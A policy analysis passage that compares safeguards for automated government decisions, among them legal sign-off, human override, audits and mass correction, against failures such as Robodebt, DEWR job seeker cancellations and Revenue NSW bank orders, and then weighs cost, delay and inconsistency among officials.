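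The proposals largely share the same safeguards. The table compares seven of these safeguards with the failures that investigators found. The comparison relies on hindsight and assumes that each agency would have applied the safeguard in good faith.

| Safeguard | Failures it would probably have caught | Failures it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sign-off before launch and after each change in the law | Bank orders that no official approved, job seeker cancellations, Robodebt averaging | Aged care results, full repayment of Dutch childcare benefit |
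| Override by an official | Aged care results that an assessor could see were unsafe | Bank orders approved by the thousand |
| Decision records | Robodebt averages, the missing choice in job seeker cancellations | An aged care formula that does not suit a rare disease |
| Public register that gives each system's legal authority | Bank orders | Robodebt and aged care, which were already public |
| Independent audit of outcomes | False Robodebt debts, the citizenship factor in the Dutch risk model | Job seeker cancellations |
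| Merits review | Wrong answers in an aged care assessment, individual Robodebt debts | The same error in the cases of people who did not apply |
| Mass correction | None, but it would have repaired more of the harm | All of them, until someone else found the fault |

Legal sign-off would have caught the most failures for the least money. A lawyer and a programmer would go through the statute and the software together, and the agency could not launch the system until the lawyer had confirmed in writing that the software matched the statute. If each had spent two weeks on the job seeker amendment at $1,000 a day, the check would have cost $20,000, compared with the roughly $873,000 in compensation that DEWR had paid by December 2025.

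The lawyer would need the authority to stop a launch. In 2014, DSS's lawyers doubted that averaging was legal, but the government went ahead. The lawyer would also need to examine what the software does, because DEWR's legal team drafted the 2022 amendment without knowing that the cancellations were automatic. Even careful lawyers can disagree, as they did over Revenue NSW's tick box. A Dutch lawyer would probably have approved full repayment, because the courts did.

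An independent audit can find harm that everyone believed was lawful, if the auditors check results against what actually happened in people's cases. If a quarter of Robodebt debts had been false, auditors who checked 200 of them against payslips would have found about 50 false debts, more than enough to stop the scheme. But an audit that compared the job seeker software with its business rules would have found no faults, so lawyers also need to check such rules against the statute.

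An override would have helped aged care assessors because they had met the person and could see what the software had missed. The official approving bank orders saw mostly green lights, so an option to reject them would have changed little. An override also would not have helped job seekers while officers did not know they had a choice.

Decision records would have helped people spot some errors themselves. The woman in the Robodebt example would have understood the mistake at once if her letter had stated the fortnightly income DHS had assumed. In the job seekers' cases, a blank where the official should have given a reason for choosing to cancel would have alerted a reviewer, but only if someone checked the record.

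Anderson wants agencies to publish the legal authority for each automated system. Revenue NSW would have struggled to do this, since the Fines Act did not authorise software to issue orders. DEWR could have cited section 6A for the job seeker system, which would have satisfied most readers.

Merits review identified the flaw in Robodebt, but each ruling applied to only one debt. A stronger rule would require an agency that loses on a point affecting many people to either appeal the ruling or apply it to all of them.

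Anderson argued that a system that can make errors on a large scale needs a plan for correcting them on the same scale, for example by waiving debts or paying people what they are owed. Automatic refunds work best when a fault leaves a complete list of the people affected, as happened with the job seeker cancellations but not the Dutch affair. Requiring agencies to pay these refunds would also give them a financial reason to look for faults early.

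### Cost, delay and inconsistent officials

Automation could still save money under these rules, though ministers may reasonably worry that the rules would cost more than it saves. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 discretionary applications a year, and each takes an official 30 minutes. That is 50,000 hours a year, or work for about 30 full-time staff. If software could grant the 80,000 clearest cases, officials would have 20,000 left, which is work for about six. The agency would also need to check a random sample of the automatic grants for fraud and error, but it should do that anyway.

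A small council cannot afford an outside audit of its parking permit software, and the public would gain little from one. Canada's impact levels sensibly limit the burden by reserving audits and overrides for serious decisions. Notices and basic records are cheap enough to require everywhere. Anderson also warned against exempting actions that do not directly affect someone's rights, because an agency might read "directly" too narrowly. For example, a demerit point does not immediately reduce a job seeker's payment, but it can lead to the payment being cancelled.

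Delay is a stronger objection to human review for benefits than for penalties. An agency loses very little if an official takes another week to approve a penalty. But a week without rent money can be serious, and an agency short of staff may leave refused applicants waiting for months. The agency could reduce the harm by paying urgent cases provisionally.

Checks before launch can also delay software that protects people. A long approval process for Revenue NSW's vulnerability model would have left more people exposed to bank orders. A system that can only spare people from enforcement could reasonably launch after a shorter check, with a full audit later.

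Inconsistent officials are also a problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making Better Practice Guide* (2025) names improved consistency as a benefit of well-designed automation. An applicant who happens to get a strict official has as much reason to complain as one harmed by a software fault, but is less likely to discover the problem, because a faulty program treats everyone with the same facts alike.

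Software can reduce inconsistency without making the decisions. An agency can use it to assign similar applications to officials at random and compare the results. If one official refuses 10 per cent and another 30 per cent over several hundred cases, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The stricter official may be treating people unfairly, or may be reading documents that the other one skips. To help find out, a manager can have a third official decide a sample of both sets of files without seeing the earlier decisions.
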